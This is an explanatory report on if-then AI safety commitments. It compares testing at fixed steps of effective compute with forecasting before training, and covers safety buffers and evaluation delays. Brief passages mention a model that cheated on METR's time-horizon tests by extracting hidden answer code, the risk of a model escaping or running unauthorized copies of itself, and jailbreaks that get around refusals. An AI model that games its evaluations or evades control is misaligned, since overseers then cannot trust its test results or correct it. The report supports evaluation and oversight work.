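# Frequent Evaluation versus Advance Forecasting as the Basis for If-Then AI Commitments

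## If-then commitments and the two ways to trigger them

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise, or a regulator's rule, that ties safeguards to what an AI model can do. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the standard form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to have them ready. People can agree to such a commitment without agreeing on when X will arrive. Even someone who thinks X will never arrive can accept it, since they expect it to require little beyond some testing.

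Someone has to determine whether the "if" condition of a commitment has been met. With an evaluation gate, a developer tests its models at set points during and after training and uses the results to decide whether to go on. With a forecast gate, the developer predicts what the finished model will be able to do before a training run begins, then uses that prediction to decide whether the run may start and under which safeguards.

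The idea took shape in 2023 at ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. It called its version a "responsible scaling policy", a statement of which capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections and at what point it would have to stop. Anthropic adopted the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) came out a week later. That autumn, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) used the present name, asking major companies to lay out "if-then" commitments to cover the period before regulation was complete. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies of this general type, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies keep revising them, and Anthropic's *Responsible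 Scaling Policy* (2026) has reached version 3.4. Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea and is not a neutral party, since the 2024 paper discloses marriage to Anthropic's president and a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The novice and the weapon

Karnofsky's example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a model that can advise a malicious person interactively, much as a human expert would, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the paper's notes, Karnofsky suggests that the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the subject, and that a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent.

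The "then" has two parts because there are two ways to get the advice out of the model. Users can often get around a model's refusals through prompts (a "jailbreak"), so the developer must deploy it only where a determined person would reliably fail to do so. Anyone who has the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, can also train it further to remove the refusals, so the developer must store the weights only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

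Under the delay clause, a developer that can't yet meet these conditions should not deploy or even store such a model until it can. A developer that discovers the capability in a finished model is already storing that model, so if its security falls short, it is in breach as soon as it learns that the commitment applies. Karnofsky notes that the developer will therefore probably have to pause further development at the first warning signs, before any model reaches the threshold.

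In September 2024, when the paper appeared, the best models seemed to be well short of this capability, but that changed quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing before release could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices, though it had not established that the models could provide it. A commitment that applies only when a model "has" a capability does not specify what to do when tests are inconclusive.

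### What a test measures and what a forecast predicts

The "if" in an if-then commitment is a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the "then" part applies. Karnofsky calls it a tripwire, and companies use other names, such as "critical capability level".

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do. The ideal one for the weapons example, which nobody can run, would give novices the model and basic equipment, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that involve a harmless substitute, but these are slow and expensive. They can also ask the model written questions about biology, which is quick and was the usual method when Karnofsky wrote. The written questions are strictly easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably far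 from the threshold, but a good score doesn't show how close a model is.

For that situation, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run. In one such test, the model would guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still lack the dangerous capability in the real world, but no practical test would be left to show that it does. The developer should then act on the strong possibility that the model has the capability.

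Results also depend on elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance in a test through better prompts, tools, supporting software ("scaffolding") or fine-tuning. A model that fails under one prompt may succeed under another. It can also succeed because it memorised similar tasks from its training data. Except in that case, a test result is a lower bound on the model's ability, and the developer doesn't know how much more the model can do.

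Two stages of training matter for the timing. In pretraining, developers feed a model enormous amounts of text and other data, which gives it broad knowledge and produces a "base model". In post-training, they refine the base model by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by reinforcement learning, in which they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when used, though larger pretraining runs still help.

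Because methods improve, raw computing power is a poor measure of how far a model has advanced. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) instead used effective compute, which is roughly the compute it would have taken to train the model without any improvement in technique. If a run uses C units of compute, and its methods get *a* times as much out of each unit as the baseline methods did, its effective compute is *a* × C. Doubling both the compute and the efficiency of the methods therefore raises effective compute fourfold. Anthropic planned to infer effective compute from measured performance, such as the model's error in predicting text held back for testing, and promised new evaluations at every fourfold rise. A forecaster can use the same scale to predict what a model with four or ten times the effective compute of today's models could do.

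### One model, from plan to later upgrades

Take a single model and follow it through.

At the planning stage, the model does not exist yet, so the developer can evaluate only its predecessors. But the developer knows the planned compute, data and methods, and can extrapolate from earlier models. A forecast gate can prevent the most at this stage, because training has not begun. The developer can shrink the run, postpone it, or improve its security first. It can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Karnofsky notes that this removal has to be finished before the run, and that repeating a run to remove more would probably be very expensive.

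**Pretraining** takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During the run, the developer can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and test them. Anthropic warned in 2023 that these tests are awkward because a half-trained model has not had the fine-tuning that would bring out its abilities, its performance may not rise in proportion to compute in the middle of a run, and serious evaluations take a long time. Forecasters are better placed than at the planning stage because they can now use data from the run itself. An evaluation or a forecast can still trigger a halt to the rest of the run, but any checkpoint already saved could still be stolen.

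**Post-training.** Developers typically alternate between training and testing at this stage, so an evaluation gate is easy to add, and the tested model resembles the one people will use. But the model keeps changing, so a reassuring result from the end of pretraining may not hold after another round of reinforcement learning. A forecast based only on pretraining compute will also have missed the capability gain from that round. The developer can still prevent internal use, release and further training.

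Employees often use a model before the public does. Anthropic's 2023 policy counted misuse by insiders among its deployment risks, and it gave a model escaping autonomously during internal use as an example of the risks of merely possessing one. Evaluating a model only at release is too late to prevent harm during internal use. With a forecast, the developer could restrict internal use before employees start using the model, though testing at the start of internal use would work nearly as well if the tests are fast. Outsiders can check very little of this, and Bengio and colleagues describe public and official knowledge of internally deployed systems as especially limited.

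Testing is best suited to decisions about release. The model is finished, testers can run their full set of evaluations, and holding the model back prevents any harm that release would have caused. Once there are good test results, a forecast of the model's present abilities adds almost nothing, though it remains uncertain what people will later manage to do with the model.

After release, developers keep fine-tuning a model and connecting it to tools, and users find better prompts. These improvements don't require repeating pretraining, and they make earlier test results out of date. A developer that serves the model from its own computers can test it again and restrict access, but it can't restrict access once the weights have been published or stolen. Karnofsky cites future enhancements as one reason it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a model has a dangerous capability.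 Even a developer that bases its release decision on well-run evaluations therefore has to forecast how much others might improve the model.

### Early guesses and late facts

A forecast comes early enough to act on but concerns a model that does not exist yet, whereas a test of a real model comes late. There are good arguments for each, and the early documents favoured testing for a reason that is partly political. METR expected its policies to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, because both could accept a rule that depended on concrete observations, provided that the evaluations were accurate enough. Much of this advantage is lost if the rule depends on a forecast, because the two groups disagree about the forecast itself. If a predicted capability were enough to halt a training run, sceptics would have to accept the halt to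 avoid a danger that they don't believe in.

However, Karnofsky argues that an if-then commitment makes little sense where the safeguard is quick and cheap, since the developer can simply adopt it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible. The framework is for safeguards that take long preparation or even new research, such as security that can protect model weights against a determined thief. Late warning does the most damage with these safeguards, because a company that needs two years to secure its data centres can make little use of a test result that arrives on the day its model crosses the threshold.

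Development costs also favor forecast gates. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars. By the time a test of the finished model gives a worrying result, the developer has spent most of that money and has a strong incentive to interpret any ambiguity favorably. A developer is under less of this pressure at a forecast gate, which comes before the main expense, though one that has already reserved the chips still faces it.

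The early policies dealt with the problem by using non-binding forecasts. Karnofsky suggests that a company predict when its models will reach the threshold and plan its safeguards around that date. In 2023, Anthropic pledged to forecast each model's capabilities before training. It described these forecasts as "not hard commitments", meant to inform executives and the board, and only a test result could stop a training run.

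### What the threshold restricts

How much lateness matters depends on which activity the commitment restricts, and this varies between policies. According to METR's summary of OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs robust safeguards before deployment and appropriate security controls during development. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to deploy it. Of the twelve policies METR compared, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

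A threshold on release is the easiest to enforce by testing, because the developer can delay release until testing is done. The delay costs the developer revenue but exposes the public to little new risk, at least if the weights are secure. A threshold on internal use leaves less time for testing, because the company's own researchers want the model as soon as it works, and testing it is a form of use.

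Storage is harder because the weights exist from the first checkpoint. Security has to be ready by the time the capability appears, so if it isn't, a positive test comes too late. In its bioweapons example, METR says that a developer that cannot prevent misuse should not deploy the model, including internally. A developer that cannot prevent theft should secure the weights as well as it can and develop no more models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. By METR's own standard, that developer should not have built the model yet, so the second recommendation can only limit the damage.

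Training is the extreme case because a model can't be tested before it is trained. Anthropic promised in 2023 to have its containment measures in place before it trained a model at the next level of danger. To keep such a promise, a developer can test a weaker model, either a predecessor or an earlier checkpoint, and act when the result reaches an alert level set below the threshold. But a developer that continues training after a score just under the alert level is assuming that the model won't reach the threshold before the next test. That assumption is also a forecast, though a short-range one, and whether it is safe depends on how far the alert level is below the threshold and how much effective compute may grow between tests.

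## Testing at fixed steps of effective compute

In September 2023 Anthropic set the interval between tests at 4x effective compute and the gap between the alert level and the capability threshold at about 6x. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar schemes with different numbers within eight months. All three companies have since replaced these documents, so the rest of this section describes past policies, but the same arithmetic still applies to any developer that tests at intervals.

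### Anthropic's 2023 protocol

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but added little to what a search engine could provide. A model would count as ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving on its own. The definition included any abilities that post-training could bring out for less than 1 percent of the total training cost, because someone who stole the weights could do the same.

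The 4x rule applied even during a training run. Anthropic would also test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. The tests could come in stages, starting with a quick multiple-choice test and saving the slow, thorough ones for models that did well on it. Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of 6x, larger than the 4x interval, so that training could continue while the testers worked.

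If a model reached the alert level and the containment measures for the next ASL (mainly security for the weights) were ready, staff would activate them and go on training. If the measures were not ready, staff would pause training and work out how dangerous the model really was. The policy numbered the possible outcomes:

- **2a:** The test was too cautious. It raised the alert more than 6x below the threshold, and the model is not close to the next level. Anthropic writes new tests and updates the policy before training resumes.
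- **2b:** The model is close to the next level. Training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- **2c:** The model has already passed the threshold. Anthropic locks down the weights immediately, and its chief executive, security chief and others decide whether to delete them. After a post-mortem, Anthropic changes the policy, for example by testing more often.
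- **2d:** A model already on sale turns out to reach the alert level after all, because earlier testers had not got its best performance. Anthropic stops supplying new customers and checks existing uses for emergencies. It expected the buffer to make full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

The protocol works as intended in outcome 2b and overshoots in outcome 2c. Anthropic wanted to stop once it had models that "just barely pass the test" but remain slightly below the real threshold.

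The choice between 2a and 2b is the awkward one, because staff would have to judge how far the model was from a threshold that no model had yet reached, while an expensive training run was paused. Anthropic did make 2a, the convenient answer, harder to choose by requiring a policy change, which the board had to approve.

### Steps of two, four and six

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, OpenAI planned to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or researchers had made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Instead of setting a numerical buffer, the framework applied restrictions if a model reached a given risk level or if OpenAI forecast that it would. In one hypothetical scenario, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will reach "critical" cybersecurity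 risk within six months. OpenAI then halts development of that model until it has mitigations in place.

In May 2024, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* called for a test at every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google also stated a buffer of the same size. It wanted the tests to raise an alert before a model came within 6x effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the threshold.

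If a developer scales up from 1 unit of effective compute to 64, the number of test rounds after the start is log 64 divided by the log of the interval between tests, rounded down. To convert steps into time, one can use Anthropic's rough 2024 estimate that, since 2018, training compute had grown 4.2x a year, better algorithms had added a further 2.8x, and post-training enhancements perhaps 3x. These multiply to about 35x a year.

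| Interval | Tests after the start, in units | Rounds | Time per step at 35x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 6 | about 10 weeks |
| 4x | 4, 16, 64 | 3 | about 20 weeks |
| 6x | 6, 36 | 2 | about 26 weeks |

Growth from 1 to 64 units contains 2.3 steps of 6x, so this rule alone wouldn't trigger a test of the model at 64 units, and the next test would come at 216. At the historical pace, a three-month time limit would usually trigger a test before effective compute had grown by 4x or 6x. But effective compute grows unevenly over a year, jumping when a developer trains a much larger model, and the compute steps are there to trigger tests when it jumps.

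### Why the buffer must be at least as large as the interval

Suppose a developer tests at every 4x increase in effective compute, at 1, 4, 16 and 64 units, and the alert level lies just above 4 units. With a 6x buffer, the threshold is near 24 units. At 4 units the model scores just below the alert level, so the developer continues training, as the rule allows. The test at 16 units triggers the alert, which leaves a margin of about 24/16, or 1.5x.

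This is the unluckiest timing. If the alert level had been just below 4 units, the test at 4 would have raised the alert and left almost the whole 6x. In general, call the alert level A, the interval r and the buffer B. The threshold is at B × A. In the worst case the model is just short of A at one test and reaches almost r × A by the next, so the smallest possible margin is

(B × A) / (r × A) = B / r.

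For the alert to come no later than the threshold, the buffer B must be at least as large as the interval r. If it is smaller, the model can overshoot the threshold by a factor of up to r / B. With a 3x buffer and 4x steps, for instance, the threshold in the example is at 12 units but the alert comes at 16, a third past the threshold.

In the worst case, Anthropic's numbers leave a 1.5x margin for training to continue during the tests. Google's leave no margin because B and r are both 6. A model could reach the threshold just as the alert comes, so the developer would have to pause training at every test point until the results were in. OpenAI's 2x steps are the least demanding because any buffer of at least 2x would meet the condition, but without a stated buffer nobody could check whether its tests did.

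The condition also assumes that effective compute captures everything that makes a model more capable. If the measure misses post-training gains, those gains use up part of the buffer. At Anthropic's informal figure of 3x a year, three months of such gains come to about 1.3x. In the worst case, total growth between two tests is 4 × 1.3, or about 5.3x, and the margin shrinks from 1.5x to 1.1x.

A developer can widen the margin by testing more often or by making the alert more sensitive. More frequent tests take more staff time, and a more sensitive alert causes more false alarms and more idle training runs. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that higher safety levels might warrant tests at every 2x increase in effective compute, or a more conservative buffer.

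### How developers measure effective compute

A developer has to infer a model's effective compute rather than measure it directly. It usually does this from the model's loss, or log-perplexity, which measures its error in predicting held-back text. The developer trains a series of models of different sizes with its baseline methods, records the loss of each, and fits a curve of loss against compute. The new model's effective compute is the amount of compute at which this curve reaches the new model's loss.

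A common form for the curve is L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is compute, and a and b are constants from the fit. If the loss falls from L₀ to L₁, effective compute has risen by a factor of

K = (L₀ / L₁)^(1/b).

The exponent b is small. If it were 0.05, a fourfold rise in effective compute would lower the loss by only about 7 percent, and an error of 1 percent in the loss would shift K by about 22 percent. A developer must therefore infer large changes in effective compute from small differences in loss, and the choice of test text matters a good deal. In 2024 Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of datasets close to the dangerous capabilities, such as coding and science, and called the method "an open research question". Google used scaling laws to combine model size, data, algorithms and compute into one number, and estimated that a 6x increase in effective compute corresponded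 to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. OpenAI's framework did not define effective compute.

Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues against effective compute as a measure because the result depends on which benchmark the developer uses, which year's methods count as the baseline, and the size of the models it compares. His example is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, which underlie today's language models. Their loss curves are not parallel, so there is no single factor by which transformers are more efficient. Where the LSTM curve flattens, the switch could register as a millionfold gain in effective compute even if the real difference in ability were small.

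Experiments also suggest that a developer could misjudge how much a large training run will increase effective compute if it estimates its efficiency gains from small runs. The 2025 paper *Rethinking LLM Advancement* tested improvements to training methods on small language models. Some of these improvements, combined, gave the same benefit as using up to 3.5 times as much compute at every size tried. Others made the smallest models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew.

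Post-training gains are harder to measure in effective compute, because letting a model reason step by step or giving it supporting software can greatly improve its work without changing its loss. This mattered less when pretraining dominated. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on reasoning post-training, synthetic data and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Anthropic had no metric for these gains and counted calendar months instead.

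Larsen would drop effective compute and run the thorough tests after, say, every 5 percent gain on a simple benchmark. This approach is easier to understand and would catch post-training gains. A developer could game it by making its model do badly on the benchmark, though Larsen points out that effective compute has the same weakness because it also depends on a benchmark. Raw compute is harder to fake, but it doesn't reflect better training methods, so tests tied to it would come too late for a model trained more efficiently.

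The dispute revived in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should use loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Companies would adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and none would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached an agreed milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded with that company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

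In *Preliminary analysis of capping pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen writes that the newly proposed cap on loss would be good on balance, although it could be incomplete and open to gaming, and developers could accumulate unused algorithmic progress under it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubts that loss is exactly the right metric but finds it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to account for a very large part of the recent acceleration.

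### The forecast inside the buffer

Every decision to continue training relies on a short-range forecast. In the worked example, that forecast is the figure of 24 units. At 4 units the developer has only a test score to go on, and it has never trained a model with six times as much effective compute. Google was open about relying on a forecast. Its alert was supposed to show when a threshold "may be reached before the evaluations are run again".

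The buffer requires a much easier forecast than a forecast gate does. A developer deciding whether to begin the whole run must predict across a 64x increase in effective compute. With the buffer, the developer predicts across only 6x, or about half a year at the historical pace, and can correct the forecast after each new test. The developer must still be right about the distance between the warning sign and the danger, but can be quite wrong about the model's general ability without causing harm.

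In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, think that developers have no good grounds for believing they know how much compute separates a warning-sign ability from the dangerous one. They divide this belief into two claims. The first is that the warning-sign ability is necessary for the dangerous one, since otherwise a model could become dangerous without ever showing the sign. The second is that there is enough compute between the two for a test to fall in the gap. They argue that nobody can rigorously establish either claim, because researchers don't understand well enough how abilities arise in a model. Both abilities might even have a common cause and appear together.

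The companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), distinguishes a smaller-than-expected gap between the warning sign and the danger threshold from no gap at all. The worked example shows why this matters. Suppose the warning sign still appears just above 4 units, but the real threshold is at 10 instead of 24. On the 4x schedule, the test at 16 finds a model already past the threshold (outcome 2c), whereas on a 2x schedule, the test at 8 would have detected the warning sign in time. If the dangerous ability instead arrives together with the warning sign, just above 4, any schedule fails, because no test can detect the sign before the model is dangerous. More frequent testing would then reduce how far the model overshoots the threshold, but it couldn't provide a warning.

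How much this matters depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart accept that thorough enough tests of the finished model could still catch a sudden ability to help with weapons before release, provided nobody has stolen the weights. They are more worried about a model that might act against its developers, because training it and using it internally could be enough to cause harm.

Their argument shows that the assumption is unproven, not that it is false. They concede that some abilities predictably come before others. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. Alerts are better justified when they test a step that the dangerous task requires than when they test a skill that has only tended to accompany it. But even a required step may come only slightly before the rest, so a well-chosen test can establish the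 order in which abilities appear without supporting the 6x figure.

### Anthropic's admission and the case for smooth progress

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the 6x requirement after trying to apply it for a year. In its October 2024 compliance review, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer. It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions instead. The revised policy dropped the requirement. Anthropic still aspired to a precise buffer, but judged the science of evaluations too immature to set one.

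It was replaced by informal estimates of how further training and better elicitation would change the results by the next round. The 4x trigger for thorough testing stayed, with one sensible addition. If a model was only just below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than 4x until the new safeguards were ready. That deals with the unlucky timing in the worked example, where the model narrowly misses the alert at 4 units and can then be trained to 16 without restriction.

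The same revision lengthened the maximum time between tests from three months to six, because Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led teams to test often at the expense of testing well. By the arithmetic above, six months of post-training gains at 3x a year would add about 1.7x, which combined with a 4x step makes 6.9x, more than the old buffer would have covered. The commentary in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called six months acceptable for now, but warned against relying on old tests and a buffer once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster.

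Anthropic argued that its rough predictions carried minimal risk "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", but that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. This is a reasonable reply to Barnett and Thiergart. If ability has risen steadily with every past increase in scale, a developer can extrapolate one more step without knowing why it rises. The reply may no longer hold if improvement has since become less smooth.

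Progress has not been steady over time. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 base models since GPT-3.5 on code from its own codebase, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, after comparing candidate curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. On METR's time-horizon benchmark, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts growth at about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024.

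These trends over time don't directly refute Anthropic's claim, which was about scale. A model can improve faster every month and still improve smoothly with each doubling of effective compute. A compute-based schedule would then adapt by itself, because the tests would come closer together, but a calendar schedule would not. On a power-law curve like the one above, a sevenfold faster fall in loss means that effective compute quadruples in a seventh of the time or less. If quadrupling used to take seven months, it would now take about one, and testing only every three months would let the entire 64x increase in the worked example pass between two tests.

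How often effective compute quadruples is hard to determine. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, OpenAI's recent losses imply a quadrupling about every four months. Anthropic's estimate of growth in compute and algorithms between 2018 and 2024, sped up sevenfold, implies one in less than a month. Two developers could both promise to test "at every 4x" and differ that much in how often they test.

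The cause of the earlier acceleration is more damaging to the smoothness argument. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. This training does not change pretraining loss, the usual measure of effective compute, so abilities rose while the measure stayed the same. A developer that tested only when the measure changed would have missed the rise. Under the 2023 protocol, only the tests scheduled by calendar would have detected it.

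The evidence from pretraining is more mixed. According to overfeed.news' summary of Pachocki's post (2026), GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI can tie abilities to loss at all, which favors Anthropic's side of the argument. But the company describes new kinds of ability that appear within fairly narrow bands of loss, and the next band is close. Loss would take nearly three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the 2022 to 2025 pace, but takes less than five months at the recent pace.

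A direct test of the 6x buffer would need scores on a dangerous task and on its warning sign, plotted against effective compute for a series of models. General trends can't replace this test, because average ability may rise smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly. But the trends do show that the conditions under which Anthropic called its rough predictions low-risk in 2024 had changed by 2026, and that the more exact predictions it thought it might need later are now worth having.

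## The delay between a capability and a test result

The buffer arithmetic above assumes that test results are available immediately. In the worst case of the running example, the model is at 16 units of effective compute when the test begins and the threshold is near 24, so the testers have to finish before effective compute grows by another factor of 1.5. Evaluation lag is the delay between a model gaining a capability and decision-makers having a usable test result. It consists of waiting for the next scheduled test, preparing a half-trained model, running the tests, interpreting the results and making the decision.

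### Where the time goes

If a capability is equally likely to appear at any moment between two tests, the average delay before the next test is half the interval. A six-month schedule therefore means an average delay of three months and a maximum of six. Outside evaluators also leave long gaps between tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two risk assessment exercises in 2026, one in February and March and the other from August to October. If a company had built a model in April, the next exercise would have begun about four months later.

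The model must then be prepared for testing, because a half-trained model follows instructions badly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required testers to fine-tune a model at least enough that it followed instructions, used tools and seldom refused, and to test versions without the safety training that might hide a dangerous ability. Outside testers depend on the developer for all of this preparation. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide and written answers to a questionnaire.

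Software can run many of the tests. Human trials take longest because testers have to recruit people and wait for them to finish. For its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic combined automated tests with expert red teaming and "uplift" trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Its study of the model's behavior alone took many hundreds of hours of expert time. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a red-teamer who spent three weeks inside Anthropic working out how a hostile Claude might start running unauthorized copies of itself. That exercise tested the company's defenses more than the model's abilities, but it suggests how long human testing can take.

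Interpreting test results can be the hardest step to schedule. METR wanted to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

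After the tests, someone has to decide what to do. Under policy 2.2, Anthropic's staff wrote up the findings in a report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. If they chose to deploy, they first shared the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic wanted to finish testing and reach a decision "ideally" within about a month of the model reaching the trigger for a thorough assessment. To keep inconclusive results from prolonging the process, the company would act as though the model had passed the threshold if staff could not show that it was far enough below it.

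The public waits longer for results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covered four weeks ending on 16 March and was published on 19 May, nine weeks later. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a published risk report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days earlier. Anthropic also has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed in public. That determination may come well after employees began using the model.

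### How far a model gets during a month of testing

Suppose, for illustration, that the run to 64 units takes 100 days at constant speed, or 0.64 units a day. The model reaches 4 units after about 6 days, 16 units after 25 days, and the threshold of 24 units 12.5 days later. If testing and deciding take 30 days and training continues, the alert from the test at 16 units arrives on day 55, when the model is at about 35 units, nearly one and a half times the threshold. Even the result of the test at 4 units would not arrive until day 36, eleven days after the test at 16 units had begun.

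Growth is slower between one generation of models and the next. As an example of yearly progress, Anthropic multiplies a 3x increase in compute by a 3x improvement in algorithms to get 9x. At that rate, growing by 1.5x takes

365 × ln 1.5 / ln 9 ≈ 67 days.

At the rate of 35x a year used above, which includes post-training gains, it takes about 42 days. The table shows the level a model that began the test at 16 units would reach by the time of the decision.

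| Time to a decision | During the 100-day run | Between generations, at 9x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 16.6 units | 16.1 units |
| 12.5 days | 24 units (threshold) | 17.3 units |
| 30 days | 35.2 units | 19.2 units |
| 42 days | 42.9 units | 20.6 units |
| 67 days | 58.9 units | 24 units (threshold) |

The earlier condition required the buffer B to be at least as large as the interval r. If the model grows by a factor g while people test and decide, B must instead be at least r × g. When testing and deciding take a month between generations, g is 1.2, so a 4x interval needs a 4.8x buffer, and Anthropic's old 6x buffer would have been enough. If that month falls in the middle of the training run, g is 2.2 and the buffer would have to be 8.8x.

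The alternative is to pause training until the test results arrive. Stopping for a month at 4 units and again at 16 would add 60 days to a 100-day run. A developer that trusted its buffer could instead keep training for 12 days after the test at 16 units began and stop only if the results were still outstanding, which would shorten the second pause to about 18 days. But this depends heavily on the threshold really being at 24 units.

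The delay matters little if the safeguards are already in place. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, but it applied protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 standard anyway. A late answer on that threshold would therefore have changed little. The delay still matters for the next threshold, where the safeguards may not exist yet.

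### Testing often or testing well

Anthropic has described how a tight schedule affected its testing. In its first year under the 2023 policy, it finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. Anthropic wrote that the extra days let its teams improve their elicitation and produce better evaluations. Even so, some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic extended the limit to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushing elicitation.

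If a thorough round of testing takes a month, testers spend four months of the year running tests on a three-month schedule. A six-month schedule cuts that to two months and gives them more time to build better tests. Running a weak test on time can be worse than running a good one late, because a false all-clear lets training continue until the next round.

Critics had accepted a six-month interval only until models came closer to being dangerous, and Anthropic's wording allowed an even longer one. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated, but did not say how often. A thorough assessment also fell due at six months, with about another month to complete it. If post-training gains come to 3x a year, seven months of them come to 1.9x, which exceeds the 1.5x margin in the running example.

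On balance, the extension was defensible in 2024, when Anthropic judged that its shortfalls posed minimal risk. It is harder to defend for a model near a threshold. Policy 2.2 let the Responsible Scaling Officer order a thorough assessment early, but that helps only if the officer has some sign that the model has changed.

### Updates that a compute schedule misses

Pretraining compute gives no such sign when the improvement comes from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) reports that advances in reasoning were letting the company improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". If a developer updates a model every month and thorough testing takes a month, each version will have been replaced by the time its test results are ready.

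Evaluators can keep up with new releases by applying an earlier finding to a new model. METR had concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max followed, METR judged that nothing critical had changed in its architecture, its training incentives or what it could act on. METR also measured its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, which was on trend. This approach saves a good deal of work, but it depends on the update being incremental. Mythos Preview's gains were above Anthropic's previous trend, so a developer could not have used an earlier finding to clear it.

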